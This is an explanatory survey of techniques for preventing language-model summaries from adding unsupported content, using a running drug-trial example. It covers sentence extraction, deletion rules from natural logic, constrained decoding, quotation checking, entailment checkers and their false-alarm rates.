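Suppose the program can keep two sentences from the drug-trial source, α is 1, and S1 to S4 have usefulness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. S1 and S2 have similar wording, so their overlap might be 0.6, while S1 and S3 overlap by 0.1 and the other pairs don't overlap. S1 with S2 then scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and S1 with S3 scores 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, the highest of any pair. The program drops S2, the sentence about the placebo group, because its wording is so similar to S1's, even though the trial was meant to compare the groups.

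Older selection programs usually took their sentences from the source. Wang and colleagues instead have a model write several summaries, split these into sentences, and select from the pool with the help of an automatic factuality score. Because a model writes the sentences, the system reduces additions but doesn't rule them out. On a benchmark where each summary covers several news articles, it raised the score of summaries by the model Llama-3-8B from 60.5 to 83.2 out of 100 on MiniCheck, a program that estimates whether a source supports a claim. Some of that gain is expected, because the system selects sentences using a similar score. But in blind comparisons, people also rated the selected summaries as more consistent with the source and only slightly less coherent.

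Copying whole sentences also takes more space than rewriting them. In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) shortened documents for another language model to read, using one program that picks source sentences and another that writes a summary. They measured the benefit by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. One selected sentence, averaging 31 tokens (words or fragments of words), reduced the perplexity of GPT-2, a small early model, from 37.8 to 33.7. A written summary of 15 tokens reduced it to 33.6, so the selected sentence was about twice as long for nearly the same benefit.

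*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a question-answering system that returns only passages copied from research papers on language processing. A small classifier labels each token in an excerpt as relevant or not, and ordinary code copies out the relevant stretches. The paper's title calls this "hallucination-free", and the system cannot invent a sentence, but choosing the right passage is much harder. On 100 pairs of a query and an excerpt, the classifier scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises including irrelevant words and missing relevant ones. The best general-purpose language model scored 48.7. The researchers also found the task difficult. For one query, they cut a 4,700-character excerpt to one 92-character sentence but kept three-quarters of another excerpt.

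### Filling in what a copied sentence leaves out

Many sentences depend on their neighbours, as S2 depends on S1 for the meaning of "did". Such sentences may contain pronouns, words such as "however", or verbs that stand in for longer phrases. Researchers call it *decontextualization* when a sentence is rewritten to mean the same alone as it did in its original place. Rewritten this way, S2 becomes "Of 100 adults given a placebo, 50 recovered within a week."

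The new words come from S1, so the source supports the result if the repair is right. The repair still adds a little to the quoted sentence, because someone had to decide that "did" meant "recovered within a week" and that the 100 people were adults, which S2 does not state. The extractive guarantee does not cover those decisions. If a program had already moved S2 after S3, it might fill in "had a rash", and the sentence would be false even though every word came from the source.

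Kane and Schubert (2023), in *Get the Gist?*, split the task into steps that a program could partly check. GPT-3.5 first put square brackets around the expressions that needed context, and a program confirmed that the sentence was otherwise identical. The model then replaced the bracketed expressions, and the program compared the sentences again. This second check accepted a result if the two versions had at least half of their distinct words in common, so it could easily miss a missing "not".

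Kane and Schubert judged 100 of the results. On average, they accepted 74.5% of the model's sentences as able to stand alone, compared with 87.5% of the human-written ones. Most of the model's sentences that both rejected still contained an unresolved pronoun or other expression, so the model usually failed by changing too little. However, its instructions allowed it to take replacements from "general knowledge" as well as from the surrounding text. A tool that must not add information would have to limit replacements to phrases in the source. It could also leave the brackets visible, as newspaper editors do, so that readers know which words to check.

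In RECOMP, Xu and colleagues put the title of the Wikipedia page before each sentence to avoid editing the sentence itself. A reader can use the title to work out what "it" or "the city" probably refers to, but a title would not explain what "did" means in S2.

### Deleting words

A tool can shorten a sentence by deleting words instead of writing a new sentence. *Compressive Summarization with Plausibility and Salience Modeling* (2020) first uses grammatical rules to propose cuts, including adjectives, adverbs, relative clauses and prepositional phrases. The rules are deliberately broad and produce some bad cuts, such as shortening "She was at the tennis courts" to "She was". A later step assesses which cuts are plausible.

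People are good at noticing deletions that break the grammar. In *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression* (2019), workers approved 78.9% of the proposed deletions of time expressions such as "tomorrow", but only 15.6% of deletions of a linking verb such as "is". But a deletion can change a sentence's meaning and still leave it grammatical. Removing one word from "The drug did not raise mortality" gives "The drug did raise mortality." Removing two from "No patients with diabetes recovered" gives "No patients recovered", which is a claim about everyone in the trial.

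*Natural logic*, a system for reasoning with ordinary sentences instead of formulas, explains when dropping a modifier is safe. MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, write x ⊑ y if x is at least as specific as y, so "patients with diabetes" ⊑ "patients". Between whole sentences, ⊑ means entailment. Now let f(x) be a sentence that contains the phrase x, and f(y) the same sentence with y in its place. The position of the phrase is

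- *upward* if x ⊑ y guarantees that f(x) ⊑ f(y)
- *downward* if x ⊑ y guarantees that f(y) ⊑ f(x).

Dropping a modifier usually makes a phrase more general. The shorter sentence then follows from the longer one if the phrase is in an upward position, but usually not if it is in a downward one.

| Original | After deletion | Position | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients with diabetes recovered | Some patients recovered | Upward | Yes |
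| No patients with diabetes recovered | No patients recovered | Downward | No |
| Every patient with diabetes recovered | Every patient recovered | Downward | No |
| Most patients with diabetes recovered | Most patients recovered | Neither | No |
| No patient without type 2 diabetes recovered | No patient without diabetes recovered | Upward | Yes |

Most positions in ordinary sentences are upward. Words such as "not", "no", "few", "without" and "fail" create downward ones, and "if" does so in the condition it introduces. "Every" is downward for the phrase right after it but upward for the rest of the sentence. Two downward words cancel out, as in the last row, where "type 2" falls under both "no" and "without". The rule covers only modifiers. A word such as "not" does not make a phrase more specific, and deleting it reverses the claim, so a safe tool would never delete it.

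Whether words can be safely deleted from a sentence containing a number may depend on how the number is read. Shortening "60 recovered within a week" to "60 recovered" is safe if "60" means "at least 60", because the position is then upward. If "60" means "exactly 60", the position is neither upward nor downward, and the shorter version could be false because a 61st person might have recovered on the tenth day. Most readers of a trial report would probably take it to mean exactly 60.

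Some modifiers also do not make a phrase more specific. A fake vaccine is not a vaccine, and a former student is not a student. Angeli, Johnson Premkumar and Manning point out in *Leveraging Linguistic Structure For Open Domain Information Extraction* (2015) that removing "about" from "about 200" makes the phrase more specific, so the deletion adds a claim even in an upward position.

Angeli and colleagues built a program that applies these rules. It identifies which positions are upward or downward, does not delete adjectives on a list that includes "fake", and uses word statistics to avoid cuts that would sound wrong, such as reducing "Alice is friends with Bob" to "Alice is friends". The program can shorten "Heinz Fischer of Austria visits the US" to "Heinz Fischer visits the US", but it will not shorten "all young rabbits drink milk" to "rabbits drink milk".

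Programs of this kind depend on a correct grammatical analysis and a complete list of special words. MacCartney and Manning's program correctly classified 76% of 75 textbook inference problems in the areas it was designed for (quantifiers, adjectives and comparatives). Several of its errors came from treating "former" as an ordinary adjective. It got only five of nine problems right on verbs of attitude such as "believe". This weakness matters for S4, where deleting "The authors say" presents an opinion as a fact. Modern parsers would probably do better than a system from 2007, but somebody would still have to specify how each such verb behaves.

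*NeuralLog* (2021) uses the opposite rule and inserts modifiers in downward-entailing positions, since "No patients recovered" entails "No patients with diabetes recovered". A tool that can only delete therefore rules out some harmless insertions but still allows harmful deletions, such as removing "with diabetes" from the second sentence.

### Inserting words from a short list

Deletion and copying often leave choppy text, so some tools also allow a few insertions. *Encode, Tag and Realize* (Malmi and Krause, 2020) describes LaserTagger, which Google researchers introduced in 2019. It gives each source word one of four tags: keep, delete, or either of these with a phrase inserted before the word. To join two sentences about Turing, it deletes the full stop and the second "Turing" and inserts "and he".

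Every phrase that LaserTagger inserts comes from a fixed list. The researchers chose the list to be as short as possible while covering as many training examples as possible, and engineers can edit it by hand. At splitting a long sentence into two, LaserTagger performed about as well as a conventional model when both had 1 million training examples, and better with 10,000 or fewer. It could also run up to 100 times faster.

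If the tool can add only common connecting words from a list, it cannot invent a name, a date or a side effect. But even "so" can add a claim. In the rash example in the table of designs, S3 and S4 report a rash and a call for a larger trial, and "so" makes the first the reason for the second. A strict list could keep "and" and leave out "so", "because" and "therefore". Pronouns are also risky, since "he" may seem to refer to the wrong person.

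*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three prompts that give a model different amounts of freedom when it builds answers from copied text. The first told the model to select relevant sentences and put them in a sensible order. The second let it write short transitions between copied passages. The third had it revise its answer repeatedly, with feedback on copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3, averaged over three sets of questions. Faithfulness combines the scores of two automatic checkers, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

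| Instruction | Faithfulness (out of 100) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer freely, with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Copy and reorder sentences | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Copy, with short transitions | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Revise towards more copying | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Allowing transitions made the text more fluent but lowered faithfulness by ten points, although Long and colleagues did not intend the transitions to introduce new facts. Faithfulness also fell for two of the other three models, but rose slightly for the smallest. Repeated revision looks like the best compromise here, though automatic checkers may simply recognise copied wording more easily than a correct paraphrase. None of these prompts guarantees copying, because a model told to copy can still write something else.

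Long and colleagues used 365 examples to train models to prefer answers that copy more from the passage they are given. On FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict well-known facts, their version of Llama-3-8B followed the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method.

### Constrained decoding

A stronger method than an instruction is to remove the model's other options. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. *Constrained decoding* changes these probabilities before the program picks. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and F is the set of tokens that the rule permits next, the new probability is

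p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) if v is in F, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over every token u in F. Forbidden tokens drop to zero, and the permitted ones grow in proportion until they add up to 1.

Suppose that the rule permits only strings found in the drug-trial source and the model has copied "Of 100" so far. S1 continues with "adults" and S2 with "given". The program also lets the model end the quotation at any point. If each word is a single token, the next step might look like this:

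| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "patients" | 0.45 | 0 |
| "adults" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "given" | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "people" | 0.05 | 0 |
| End of quotation | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.50, so each one's probability doubles. "Patients" originally had the highest probability and looks like a harmless paraphrase, but the program cannot pick it. If the program picks "adults", the model must continue with "given" or stop.

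*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of this kind for work such as aircraft maintenance, where mechanics have to follow certified manuals exactly. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The mask then allows only tokens that continue a passage in the source, until the model closes the bracket. The model can do this several times in one answer.

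The researchers tested three models on medical, general and aerospace questions. With the mask, between 98% and 100% of the bracketed quotations were verbatim, compared with 37% to 96% when the same models wrote quotations without it. The few failures with the mask seem to come from how models divide text into tokens. Some tokens, such as "[S", combine a bracket with the first letter of the next word. The program did not recognise these as opening brackets, so the mask never switched on and the model generated the quotation without restriction.

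The mask reduced fluency only slightly. Similarity to the reference answers changed by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose for one of the models. Average response times roughly doubled, from 1.3–1.6 seconds to around 3. The mask did little to help models choose the right passage, however. On the aerospace questions, the quotations exactly matched the reference answer 19% to 40% of the time with the mask and 18% to 40% without it.

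Signé and colleagues' guarantee also covers only individual quotations. A model can copy "Of 100 given a placebo" from S2, close the bracket, open another and copy "60 recovered within a week" from S1. Both quotations are verbatim, but together they contradict S2. The mask also doesn't apply to words outside the brackets.

A simple mask can fail even at exact copying, because the model must still identify where the passage starts and stops. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce particular passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random strings that resembled security keys. Three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters copied the passages perfectly 51.9% of the time on average. A mask that allowed only continuations found in the source left this almost unchanged, at 51.6%. With the mask, the models copied code more accurately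 but failed every contract task, which required putting the clauses inside JSON, a data format that adds its own characters. Larger models also have difficulty, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro copying the contract clauses correctly 56.0% of the time.

Some errors were tiny, such as a lower-case "p" for a capital in a random key. In other cases the model continued past the end of the passage or stopped after its first sentence. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these mistakes mostly happened where the model gave nearly equal probability to the next source token and some alternative. They trained a small add-on, CopyGen, to adjust the probabilities at those points, which raised the average to 70.3%. Training the models themselves on the task raised it to 91.3%, and using both raised it to 95.2%. CopyGen returns to ordinary generation when it rejects a copy, so it improves reliability but doesn't provide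 the guarantee that a mask does.

### Free text with checked quotations

In the loosest design, developers let the model write anything but ask it to support each claim with a verbatim quotation. A program then searches the source for each quotation. The method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so it works with any chatbot, and the check takes a few lines of code.

Recent large models usually quote their sources exactly. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines. With prompting alone, eleven supplied a verbatim quotation for over 90% of their claims, while the other three, all smaller models, did so for 36% to 57%. *VetScore* (2026) found a similar spread in answers about veterinary medicine, where 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro exactly matched the source, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4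 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, so a failed match doesn't always mean the model invented something.

Developers often loosen the comparison because innocent mismatches are common. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations in a database about plants and animals and found that 90.1% were verbatim. Some of the rest failed only because the database stored quotation marks with a backslash in front. Ignoring such differences is safe. Zhang and colleagues also ignore capitalisation and accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. GPT-5.4's score in VetScore rises from 80% to 93% under a looser comparison, largely because the model often uses ellipses. Accepting ellipses is riskier, however, because a rule that ignores whatever the dots replace would accept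 "The drug did … raise mortality" as a quotation from a source that contains "did not raise mortality".

*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how original research papers are, goes further and uses approximate matching. It accepts a quotation if a score for shared tokens exceeds 0.6. This tolerates errors from converting PDF files to text, but it could also accept "The drug did raise mortality" as a quotation of "The drug did not raise mortality", since all its words appear in the original in the same order. It would be safer to list the harmless differences, such as spacing and quotation marks, remove them from both texts and then require an exact match.

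A verbatim quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but another language model, acting as judge, found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 supplied them for 98.3% of its claims, and they fully supported 75.6%. Most of the remaining claims had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the source usually supported the model's claims, but the model had quoted too little of it.

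### Code and structured data

A program can give a much stronger guarantee for computer code, because the rules of a programming language determine exactly how to read it. A *parser* turns code into a tree showing its structure. In Python, "x=1+2" and "x = 1 + 2" produce identical trees, since the extra spaces mean nothing. A code formatter, which tidies a program's layout, can parse the code before and after its changes and reject the result if the trees differ. Black, a widely used Python formatter, does this by default but allows a few harmless differences.

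The same test would work on code that a language model had tidied. It would catch omissions as well as additions, because the two trees have to be equal. It would also reject some harmless changes, such as replacing "1+2" with "2+1", which gives the same result but a different tree. No program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code behave identically, so formatters compare structure instead. A Python tree leaves out comments, the notes that programmers write for each other, so a model could add a false comment without changing the tree. A separate check would have to compare the comments as text.

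A program can check structured data in a similar way. For example, a database might record that 60 of 100 people recovered on the drug and 50 of 100 on the placebo. The program can compare two versions of the database value by value, ignoring the order of the entries. For a summary that may leave things out, it can check that every entry in the summary also appears in the source. The check must keep each number with its name, or the program might accept "60 recovered on the placebo" because "60" and "placebo" both appear in the source.

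Ordinary prose has no equivalent test. "The authors say a larger trial is needed" and "A larger trial is needed, according to the authors" mean the same but have different grammatical trees. Moving "50 did" after the sentence about the rash changes its meaning but not its words or grammar. Converting the prose to data first would allow an exact comparison, but the person or model doing the conversion can make mistakes. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* attaches a quotation to most of the values it extracts for this reason, and warns that a quotation found in the source may still not support the value.

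## Testing whether the output follows from the source

A program cannot compare two pieces of prose as exactly as two syntax trees, but it can estimate whether one supports the other. This allows a looser design in which the model writes freely and a checker rejects whatever the source does not support. Such a tool could print "Ten more people recovered on the drug than on the placebo", which a copying tool could not, because the number ten does not appear in the source. But the guarantee that the output adds no information then depends on the checker's accuracy.

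### Three labels for a pair of texts

Most checkers perform some version of *natural language inference* (NLI), in which a program receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. As *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains, the label records whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open. These labels are usually called *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*.

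With S1 as the premise, "More than half of the adults on the drug recovered within a week" is an entailment, "Only 40 of them did" is a contradiction, and "The drug was expensive" is neutral. A rule against additions rejects both contradictory and neutral sentences, which is why many checkers merge those two labels into "unsupported".

### Scoring sentences in pairs

Early attempts to check summaries this way went badly. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which ready-made NLI models reached 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. The paper attributes this to length, because the models were trained on pairs of sentences but tested on whole news articles. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the last sentence was wrong. When the same model compared the texts one sentence at a time, its highest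 score for that last sentence was 0.04.

SummaC's simpler version splits the source into sentences i and the output into N sentences j. An NLI model estimates E_ij, the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j. The summary's score is

(1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij.

The program keeps the highest score for each output sentence and averages these scores. In the news example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. A more elaborate version learns to use all the scores for each output sentence instead of only the highest.

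Laban and colleagues tested both versions of the checker on six collections of news summaries. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of sound summaries a checker accepts and the share of faulty ones it catches. Guessing scores 50%. The simpler version scored 72.1% and the elaborate one 74.4%.

Averaging sentence scores can hide an addition in a long text. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) also describes taking the minimum, which would be 0.04 here. If no additions are allowed, the test has to use the minimum.

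The table applies the method to three sentences that a model might write about the drug trial. The scores are invented.

| Source sentence | "60 of the 100 adults on the drug got better within a week" | "Ten more people recovered on the drug than on the placebo" | "A larger trial is needed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| S2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| S3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| S4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
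| Best match | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The sentence about ten more people follows from the source, but the checker would reject it because S1 doesn't give the placebo count and S2 doesn't give the drug count. Even a perfect NLI model would label every pair in that column neutral, so the error comes from keeping only the best single match. "A larger trial is needed" doesn't follow from the source because it drops the attribution, but it shares so many words with S4 that a model could easily score it highly.

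Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on sentences that combine several others. They also tried comparing output sentences with blocks of two source sentences, which scored 74.7%. Such blocks would put S1 and S2 together, but one more sentence at the start of the source would separate them.

The training data did little to prepare models for claims that need several sentences of evidence. *WiCE* (2023) notes that such claims were rare in older fact-checking datasets. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that specialised NLI models were still worse than a simple similarity measure at ranking evidence spread over several sentences, possibly because they give a sentence that supports only part of a claim about the same score as an irrelevant one.

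### Comparing answers to questions

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) compared answers instead of sentences. Their program hides a name or noun phrase in an output sentence, and a trained model turns the rest into a question. Another model looks for the answer in the source, and the program measures how well that answer matches the hidden phrase. For "60 people recovered on the placebo", the question might be "How many people recovered on the placebo?" The answer in the source is 50, which shows that the output is wrong.

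The sentence about ten more people still fails, because the answering model copies its answers from the source, which doesn't contain "ten". But "The drug speeds recovery" might pass. The program could ask "What speeds recovery?" and get the answer "the drug", because the question takes the unsupported verb "speeds" for granted.

On Laban and colleagues' benchmark, FEQA scored 58.7%. QuestEval, a related program that also generates questions from the source and so can detect omissions, scored 69.4%. Both were slow; FEQA processed about 34 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC.

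### Splitting claims and asking a large model

A single sentence can mix supported and unsupported material. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims. A claim-splitting checker tests each one separately. The paper's benchmark also labels correct outside knowledge separately from invention, so a developer could see which of the two a model is adding.

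A text's score depends on how the program splits it into claims. If one of four claims is an addition, the text is 75% supported, but if the program splits the same text into eight claims and only one is an addition, it is 87.5% supported. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn against comparing results from different splitting methods.

The simplest design gives a large model the source and the claim and asks whether the source supports the claim. This worked only moderately well at first. *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) lists results for ChatGPT on the SummaC benchmark that average 69.5%, below the method also named SummaC. The paper's own method instead measured how much seeing the source raised a model's probability of writing the summary, and it averaged 73.0%.

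A model may also favour text written by its own family of models. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the FACTS benchmark therefore combined scores from three judges made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Current checkers

The strongest checkers now read the claim alongside the whole source, so they can combine S1 with S2. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained *FaithLens*, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give a verdict and explain it. A larger model wrote the training explanations, and the researchers discarded those that came with a wrong verdict or did not help. They then rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

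FaithLens had a macro-F1 score of 86.4 across twelve tasks, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each label. On the task that most requires combining evidence, FaithLens and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.9. Running 1,200 checks cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

Eleven of the twelve tasks come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labeled claims. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the task as deciding whether evidence documents support a statement. By November 2026, "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, held the top five places on its leaderboard. The best, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.5% balanced accuracy.

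*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) matched that figure by combining three models from different companies. The system asks the models questions about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they fixed its design before running the test and released all 29,320 verdicts. They estimate a margin of error of about one point either way, so the system's tiny lead over nimble-v4-max is not evidence that it performs better.

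| Checker | Design | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | One small model with explanations | Twelve tasks, corrected labels | 86.4 macro-F1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Large model as judge | Same twelve tasks | 86.1 macro-F1 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | LLM-AggreFact | 79.5% balanced accuracy |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | LLM-AggreFact | 79.5% balanced accuracy |

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens with a different measure and a cleaned version of the data, so its higher score does not show that it is the better checker. Scores can change a lot between tests. In *InFi-Check* (2026), a checker trained for the purpose scored 93.7% balanced accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 90.0% and MiniCheck only 68.4%.

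Splitting claims seems to matter less than it did. It raised FaithLens's score by only 0.2 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by the same amount. It may still help with whole summaries. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 verdicts on news summaries that their system got right and one of its component models got wrong. Eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

### Counting entities, relations and quantities

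Some checkers compare particular kinds of content instead of judging the text as a whole. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, extract names, relations (who did what to whom) and numbers from a text, score each kind separately and combine the scores. Their number matching allows simple arithmetic, so "ten more" could pass. It also accepts anything within 5%, so "62 recovered" would match the source's 60. It uses a number's context only to break ties, so swapping the two recovery counts might not lower the number score.

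CHI raises an output's score for material that also appears in a human-written summary, even if the source lacks it, so it does not really test for additions. For example, the election year "2016" would raise a summary's score if the BBC's own summary had included it.

CHI's rankings of 16 summarising systems correlated well with people's average ratings of overall quality (0.66, where 1 is perfect), but poorly with their ratings of consistency with the source (0.25). For individual summaries, its correlation with the consistency ratings was only 0.08, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck. Katwe and colleagues themselves recommend MiniCheck for flagging individual summaries. Their worked examples are also hard to trust, because they include scores of 0.92 and 0.95 for names or numbers, while the published formula allows no score above about 0.64.

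*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that examines relations more closely. The program records negation, so it would distinguish "did not raise mortality" from "did raise mortality". But it skips reporting verbs, because the researchers consider them to carry no factual content. It would therefore extract no relation between "the authors" and "say" from S4, and could not detect that a summary had dropped the attribution.

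### Where the correct label is unclear

Researchers measure checkers against human labels, and people often disagree about whether a source supports a sentence. In four of the SummaC collections, several people labelled each summary, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Durmus and colleagues found that people agree least about the summaries that use the most new wording. Si and colleagues used cleaned data because an earlier audit had judged 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

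People who agree that a sentence is wrong may mark different words in it. In "The drug speeds recovery", one annotator might mark "speeds" and another the whole sentence. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations and found that in 22.3% of them, one person's marks fell inside the other's. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

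Incomplete labels can also make a checker look worse than it is. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether model judges detected answers that repeated a planted error. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had flagged a real error other than the planted one.

Plausible inferences are a deeper problem because the definition of support often allows them. Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true "According to the given doc". This test is close to the relaxed entailment that lets meaning drift, and it also hides missing attributions. Most people would accept "According to the document, a larger trial is needed" as a fair report of S4, but the test phrase supplies the attribution that the summary left out. What a model judge has learned about the subject can also skew its verdict.

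*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes how this could go wrong in an assistant's memory. Someone tells the assistant, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The system records that Alice was elevated to administrator status, and a later step gives her access she never had. Kwon built a tool that looks for lost negations, hedges ("perhaps") and attributions, partly with word lists. On text not used for tuning, the negation list found 94% of the cues that experts had marked, but the attribution list found only 49%, because English has many ways to credit a claim to someone. On a smaller sample, asking a model about each sentence raised the figure for attributions from 45% to 60%.

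In some fields, a source can support a statement without entailing it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) explains that a court case may support a lawyer's statement by analogy or precedent. Telling models to check the statement against the cited page helped them find more bad citations, but raised the false-alarm rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points.

Long sources also make the test harder. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. It was lowest, at 75.8%, for sources of 400 to 799 words, so length is not the only factor.

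### What the error rates mean for a reader

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences and 2% of them contain additions. A checker catches 80% of additions and wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences. It catches 16 of the 20 additions but also flags 98 of the 980 sound sentences, so only 16 of its 114 flags, or 14%, are correct. This share is low despite the checker's fairly high accuracy because sound sentences far outnumber additions.

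The table keeps the 2% but replaces the other invented rates with measured ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested checkers on real peer reviews, and Kwon's figures are for an optional part of FACTWASH that looks for additions.

| Checker | Additions caught | Sound text flagged | Additions caught, of 20 | Sound sentences flagged, of 980 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
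| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 77.2% | 18.1% | 15 | 177 | 8% |
| GauntletScore, one set of news summaries | 57.9% | 5.0% | 12 | 49 | 19% |
| FACTWASH's addition detector | 30% | 9% | 6 | 90 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B trained for HalluPeer | 100% | 22.1% | 20 | 217 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in HalluPeer | 85% | 0.3% | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Claude Opus 4.7's result is by far the most encouraging, and nearly all of its advantage comes from its low false-alarm rate. But HalluPeer's set of real reviews contained only 20 hallucinations, of which Claude caught 17, so its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 64% to 95%. Reviews also differ from summaries, so the detection rate may be different for summaries.

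The share of correct flags rises when additions are more common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four ways of supplying guideline text to a question-answering system. With the best one, 50.6% of flags were correct, so about half of the flags a cardiologist reviewed would still be false alarms.

A checker with GauntletScore's average rates could still save a human editor a lot of work. The editor would read 193 flagged sentences instead of 1,000, and about 5 additions would remain instead of 20. But many of the flagged sentences would be sound, and the editor would have to keep reading them carefully. Hobbs and Hinson point out that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms.

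A program could instead delete every flagged sentence. About 807 sentences would remain, and the share containing additions would fall from 2% to 0.6%, but the program would also delete nearly a fifth of the faithful sentences. Requiring every sentence in a document to pass would be worse, because a faithful 20-sentence summary would pass only about 2% of the time if false alarms were independent.

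### Checkers that favour copying

False alarms tend to fall on sentences that faithfully paraphrase the source. On WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, GauntletScore wrongly rejected 29% of the supported ones. Many of the errors sampled from that test involved a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a detector with a similar bias. In one part of its test, eight of nine false alarms came from faithful paraphrases. In another, which checked the size of figures, the detector missed 46.6% of the errors.

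Some tools treat new wording as a warning sign. In their earlier paper on abstractiveness, Katwe and colleagues scored how much new wording a model's summary and a human-written one contained, and marked the model's summary as high-risk if its score was more than twice the human one's. This flagged 22 of 50 news summaries by a model called Pegasus, but they did not report how many of the 22 contained additions. The misleading version with S2 after S3 would look safe under this measure, since every word comes from the source. General similarity scores are no substitute, since they can stay high for a corrupted document.

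Entailment checkers also pass copied sentences easily. In CHI's comparison, MiniCheck gave seven of the 16 systems a perfect score, largely because most systems copied or nearly copied their sources. Those scores are correct if the only question is whether the systems added anything. But a developer who deletes flagged sentences, or picks the highest-scoring draft, will get more copying and less of the rewording that the free-writing design was meant to allow.

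### Training or filtering against the checker

Using a checker to choose between outputs can make its errors more common in the selected text. Laban and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that choosing summaries with an NLI model could increase the number of inconsistencies. The selected summaries were the ones the model scored highest, and some ranked that high only because the model had scored them incorrectly.

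Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a program rewords each rejected sentence and tries again, up to five versions in all, and every version keeps the unsupported addition. GauntletScore misses 22.8% of unsupported claims on average. If each version had an independent 22.8% chance of passing, at least one would pass 73% of the time (1 − 0.772⁵). The real figure would probably be lower, because a checker that catches one version is likely to catch similar ones. Still, an error rate measured on first attempts doesn't apply to text that a program has revised until it passed.

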